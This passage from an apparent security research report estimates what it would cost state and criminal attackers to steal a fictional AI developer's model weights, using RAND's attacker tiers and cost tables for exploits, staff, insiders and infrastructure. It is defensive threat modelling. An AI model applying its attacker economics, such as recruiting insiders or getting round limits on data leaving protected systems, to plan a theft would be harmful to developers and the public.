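A fuller estimate has to include people and equipment as well as exploits. The next table gives the estimated cost of one attempt to break into a fictional developer with four independent layers of defense. The attacker is a newcomer that has to buy everything it needs.

| Line | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four exploits | $120,000 | $1.2 million | $12 million | Published prices; the number needed is an assumption |
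| Staff time | $390,000 | $3.7 million | $30 million | Assumed team sizes and rates of pay |
| Test copy of the target's systems | $50,000 | $600,000 | $5 million | Assumption; no published price |
| Human sources | $50,000 | $400,000 | $5 million | Assumed payments and acceptance rates |
| Servers and other infrastructure | $10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | One published figure; low and high are assumptions |
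| **Total** | **$620,000** | **$6 million** | **$52.5 million** | |

The central exploit price is $300,000, between the average Williams received for each stolen Trenchant tool and the average his contracts promised. The low price of $30,000 is a forum seller's asking price, and the high price of $3 million is a broker's maximum offer. The central price could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

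The central figure for staff time is the 148 person-months of the invented operation described earlier, at $25,000 a month. The low figure starts from *Modelling large scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems*, which estimates that attacks by advanced persistent threats (skilled, usually state-backed groups) take tens to hundreds of people and at least 10,000 hours of work. Those 10,000 hours are about 63 person-months, priced here at the $75,000 a year that i-Soon may have earned per employee. The high figure is OC4's full team of 100 people for a year, at the assumed American rate of $300,000 each.

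The human-source line uses the earlier recruitment example, in which an attacker spent $400,000 on average for a 20 percent chance of recruiting anyone. The estimate treats a source as helpful but not necessary, because if the attacker's only path required one, the overall chance of success could not exceed 20 percent.

For SL4, RAND suggests that hardware should limit the data leaving the protected systems to around 5 percent of the size of the weights each year. Even if the thief needed only a tenth of the weights, copying them would take two years, twice as long as an OC4 operation lasts. The estimate assumes that one of the four exploits gets around this limit. If no such exploit exists, the attacker can't steal the weights this way on any budget.

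A state that already has some of the tools pays less. The next table assumes that it owns the four exploits and a practice network, and that adapting existing malware saves it 30 of the 148 person-months in the central case.

| Line | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $390,000 | $2.95 million | $30 million |
| Adapting its practice network | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
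| Human sources | $50,000 | $400,000 | $5 million |
| Servers and other infrastructure | $10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| **Total** | **$460,000** | **$3.55 million** | **$36.5 million** |
| Exposure cost of the four exploits | $6,000 | $120,000 | $4.8 million |

The exposure cost uses the same exploit prices, with an assumed 5, 10 or 40 percent chance that each exploit is discovered. The total excludes this cost, as explained earlier, but a state might still refuse to risk its tools, especially in the high case.

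Owning the tools cuts the central total by about 40 percent. RAND is therefore right to object that a state's marginal cost is lower than the full price, but the saving is smaller than an estimate based on exploits alone would suggest. Staff time makes up 83 percent of what the state still spends.

### Which line drives the spread

The newcomer's highest total is 85 times its lowest. An estimator can find the sources of that spread by changing one line at a time and leaving the others at their central values.

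| Line changed | Newcomer's total at the low value | Newcomer's total at the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $2.7 million | $32.3 million |
| Four exploits | $4.9 million | $16.8 million |
| Human sources | $5.7 million | $10.6 million |
| Test copy | $5.5 million | $10.4 million |
| Servers and other infrastructure | $5.9 million | $6.4 million |

Staff time matters most, and the size of the team matters more than its pay. At the American rate, going from 63 to 1,200 person-months raises the cost of labour from $1.6 million to $30 million. Paying the largest team at i-Soon's rate instead would cut its cost only to $7.5 million.

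The effect of an error depends on how large the line is to begin with. If a line makes up a share s of the total and its true price is k times the estimate, then:

**true total ÷ estimated total = 1 + s × (k − 1)**

Exploits make up 20 percent of the newcomer's central total. If they cost ten times more than estimated, the total is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8 times the estimate, or $16.8 million. If they cost a tenth as much, the total falls by only 18 percent, to $4.9 million. Underestimating exploit prices is therefore a much worse mistake than overestimating them by the same factor. If exploits made up half of the total, a tenfold underestimate would make the true total 5.5 times the estimate.

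Several lines can also be wrong at once. The next table varies exploits and staff time together.

| | Staff time $390,000 | Staff time $3.7 million | Staff time $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploits $120,000** | $1.6 million | $4.9 million | $31.2 million |
| **Exploits $1.2 million** | $2.7 million | $6 million | $32.3 million |
| **Exploits $12 million** | $13.5 million | $16.8 million | $43.1 million |

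Suppose each central value has a 50 percent chance of being right, and each low or high value has a 25 percent chance. If the two lines are independent, the newcomer's total is within OC4's $10 million ceiling 56 percent of the time. But the average total is $14.2 million, because a few expensive cases pull it up. An analyst who reported only the average would conclude that the attack was too expensive for OC4, although OC4 could more likely than not afford it.

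The two lines are probably not independent, since a developer that is hard to study may also take better exploits to break into. If they always moved together, the average total would still be $14.2 million, but the chance of a total of $10 million or less would rise to 75 percent.

Other risk models have the same difficulty. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models the harm that AI-enabled attacks could do. It acknowledges that several of its inputs are its authors' own guesses and that measurements of some inputs, including the security of model weights, may not be public. It recommends an attack tree or a causal graph to show how the steps depend on one another.

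These ranges also make it harder to compare defences. If a developer's new defences forced the newcomer to buy eight exploits instead of four, the central total would rise by 20 percent. The increase would be less than 1 percent with cheap exploits and a large team, but 89 percent with expensive exploits and a small team. Comparing the developer with and without a defence is only reliable if the errors affect every line of the estimate about equally.

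### If AI makes exploits cheaper

The low exploit price looks more realistic than it did a year ago. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes a browser attack that the security firm XBOW built in August 2026 with AI agents running a publicly available model. The attack used three previously unknown flaws and required only that the victim load a web page. Google fixed the flaws and paid XBOW its top reward of $250,000.

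One XBOW researcher built the chain with the agents in six days, for about $40,000 in AI charges. He wrote that before language models, the same job would have taken four people six to nine months. At $25,000 a person-month, their time would have cost $600,000 to $900,000. Even if the researcher worked ten hours a day, his own time at that rate would add only about $9,000, bringing the total to around $50,000.

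But XBOW had been working on the problem for months, and its first full chain took two months. If four people spent those two months on it, their time cost $200,000. A newcomer would have to pay for that learning before it could produce a chain in six days. XBOW also nearly lost the chain because Google already knew about one of the flaws, and it could continue only because it had prepared spare exploits. An attacker that wants a spare for every exploit needs twice as many.

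If each of the four exploits cost $50,000, the newcomer's total would fall from $6 million to $5 million. AI would have a larger effect if it also replaced labour. In the earlier example where AI did most of the work except management and support, the operation still needed 63 person-months, which cost $1.6 million. With both savings, the total is $2.9 million, less than half the central estimate.

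This makes it harder to rule out a well-funded crime group. Leaving out pay, the newcomer would spend $1.3 million. Without the human source, it would spend $900,000, which is within OC3's ceiling. With about 60 person-months, the group would also have almost enough people, so it could afford an attempt. That is little evidence of whether the attempt would work against a developer at SL4.

XBOW's costs may not carry over to a well-defended AI developer. Its agents worked from the browser's public source code, and attackers would have no such access to the developer's private software. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, a benefit that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes its model leaves out. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws.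 An estimator should therefore keep the range for exploits wide rather than replace it with XBOW's figure.

### Do RAND's budgets include salaries?

Staff time is the largest cost, so the comparison with RAND's tiers depends heavily on whether the budget ceilings include pay, which RAND doesn't specify. One way to test this is to divide each ceiling by the number of person-years in the tier's definition. RAND gives a duration of one year for OC4 but only "several months" for OC3 and "years" for OC5, so the table uses several assumed durations for each of those two tiers.

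| Tier | Duration | Person-years | Ceiling per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 3 months (assumed) | 2.5 | $400,000 |
| OC3 | 6 months (assumed) | 5 | $200,000 |
| OC4 | 1 year | 100 | $100,000 |
| OC5 | 2 years (assumed) | 2,000 | $500,000 |
| OC5 | 3 years (assumed) | 3,000 | $333,000 |
| OC5 | 5 years (assumed) | 5,000 | $200,000 |

OC4's $10 million budget allows $100,000 for each person-year, so salaries alone could use it up. The earlier figure of $30 million for 100 American person-years is three times the budget, and even the lowest estimate based on i-Soon's revenue per head leaves only $2.5 million for everything else.

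For the other tiers, whether pay fits the budget depends on how long the operation is assumed to last. At the American rate, ten people would cost an OC3 operation $750,000 over three months, leaving $250,000 of its $1 million budget for purchases. Over six months they would cost $1.5 million, which exceeds the budget. An OC5 operation would spend $900 million of its $1 billion budget on pay over three years, and would need $1.5 billion for pay over five years.

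OC4 also has less money per person-year than OC3 does at either duration, although it is the more capable tier. It has 20 times as many person-years as a six-month OC3 operation but only ten times the budget. That would be strange if RAND had meant the budget to cover pay, but it makes more sense if the budget covers purchases for the operation and the attacker's organisation pays its staff separately. OC1 supports this reading too, because it includes hobbyists, who don't pay themselves a salary.

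This is an inference from the numbers, and RAND's experts may not have had an exact accounting in mind, so an estimator should show the totals both ways.

| Attacker and what counts | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, with pay | $620,000 | $6 million | $52.5 million |
| Newcomer, without pay | $230,000 | $2.3 million | $22.5 million |
| State with tools, with pay | $460,000 | $3.55 million | $36.5 million |
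| State with tools, without pay | $70,000 | $600,000 | $6.5 million |

For simplicity, the rows without pay still include the time spent recruiting human sources. In the central case, a state's purchases cost $600,000, which is within the ceiling for OC3. A crime group with the same $600,000 couldn't carry out the attack, because it would lack the exploits, the practice network and most of the staff. The two attackers differ here in what they already have, which the dollar ceilings leave out.

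### A hundred operations a year

RAND thinks a top cyber-capable nation can run 100 OC4 operations a year. At full size, these would take 10,000 person-years and the $1 billion mentioned earlier. The national figures RAND cites give a rough idea of whether this is plausible.

The US Department of Defense's $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 would easily cover the $1 billion, and RAND reports another $2.6 billion for training. North Korea's alleged $400 million to $800 million would pay for only 40 to 80 such operations, even if it spent all of it on them. Finding the 10,000 people looks possible for China. RAND cites Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, as implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers, of whom 10,000 would be less than 6 percent.

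Including pay makes the 100 operations harder to fit within American budgets. At $300,000 each, 10,000 person-years cost $3 billion. If the $1 billion for purchases is separate, the total is $4 billion, more than the Department of Defense's whole allocation for cyber operations. This suggests that few of the 100 operations would use the full 100 people and $10 million. It doesn't show that RAND is wrong, because the intelligence agencies have their own budgets.

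The leaked US budget also suggests that typical operations are smaller than OC4's full size. At that size, 100 person-years each, the 231 offensive operations of 2011 would have needed 23,100 person-years. The NSA's implant project, GENIE, requested 1,870 positions for 2013, or about eight for each 2011 operation. GENIE's staff may not have carried out those operations, but the two staffing figures differ by a factor of 12.

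SecurityWeek reports that nearly 75 percent of the 231 operations were against top-priority targets. That is about 170 operations in one year, far more than the "handful" that RAND puts in OC5. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that every operation against an important target has an OC5 budget.

If a state ran 100 operations a year and each needed four new exploits at $300,000 each, it would spend $120 million on them, almost five times the leaked budget's $25.1 million increase for buying flaws. A state is more likely to develop many of its own exploits and to reuse exploits across operations.

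### What the ceilings leave out

The budgets are upper limits, so an OC4 operation may have only $2 million to spend. A state will also not necessarily abandon an attack because it costs $11 million. An estimate within a factor of two of a ceiling is too close to place the attack in either tier.

Some of a state's advantages have no market price. RAND points out that Chinese law requires people who find software flaws to report them to the state before telling the vendor. A government with such a law can learn about flaws without buying them. RAND also warns that developers will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power domestically. An agency that can order a company to give it access doesn't need a bribe or an exploit, so adding up component prices would greatly overstate its costs.

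The tiers also describe operations, so the same state can spend much more on attacking one company than another. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, argues that the incentive to steal models grows with the cost of developing them. If a model cost a trillion dollars to train, the expert says, hacking the company would cost far less.

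The same reasoning applies to much cheaper models. Suppose the weights are worth $200 million to a state, close to the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. Even at the newcomer's highest total of $52.5 million, an attempt would be worthwhile with more than about a 26 percent chance of success. At the central estimate of $6 million, a 3 percent chance would be enough. An attacker that values the weights this highly has good reason to move from an OC4 budget to an OC5 one. But it can reallocate money faster than people, and an OC5 operation also needs expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

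Being able to pay for an attempt also doesn't guarantee success. In the central case, each attempt takes a state 118 person-months and $600,000 in purchases. An OC4 operation has 1,200 person-months, enough for ten attempts, which would use $6 million of its $10 million. If each attempt had an independent 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 89 percent. But attempts by ten teams on the same company in the same year would hardly be independent. If the developer halved the attacker's chances after each failure, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 35 percent.

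### Results that hold across the ranges

Lack of money would not stop an OC5 operation. The highest total in the estimate is about 5 percent of the tier's $1 billion budget, so the real cost would have to be 19 times that total to exceed it. A developer that wants to stop such an operation has to rely on defences that work however much the attacker spends.

A state that already has tools and staff can also afford the purchases in every case, since they cost at most $6.5 million. But if its salaries count toward OC4's ceiling, the high case costs $36.5 million, which exceeds that ceiling.

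An outsider with an OC2 budget can't afford to break into this developer. The cheapest set of purchases an outsider would need costs $230,000, 23 times OC2's ceiling. An insider who already has access may need none of these purchases.

The estimated total runs from well under $1 million to more than $50 million, so it doesn't show whether a newcomer with $10 million could afford the attack. Cost alone doesn't rule out an OC3 group either. Such a group could pay for the cheapest case even with salaries included, although that case requires every line item to be at its lowest value at once.

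A better estimate of the number of people an attack needs would narrow these ranges more than better exploit prices would. A developer at SL3 or above can collect some evidence of that number, because RAND expects it to hire elite outside teams to attack its systems. If the testers recorded how many person-months they spent, including on approaches that failed, the developer would have a measured figure for labor, the largest cost in the estimate. An outside attacker would probably need more time than the testers, because RAND also expects the testers to receive the system's design, its code and employee credentials.
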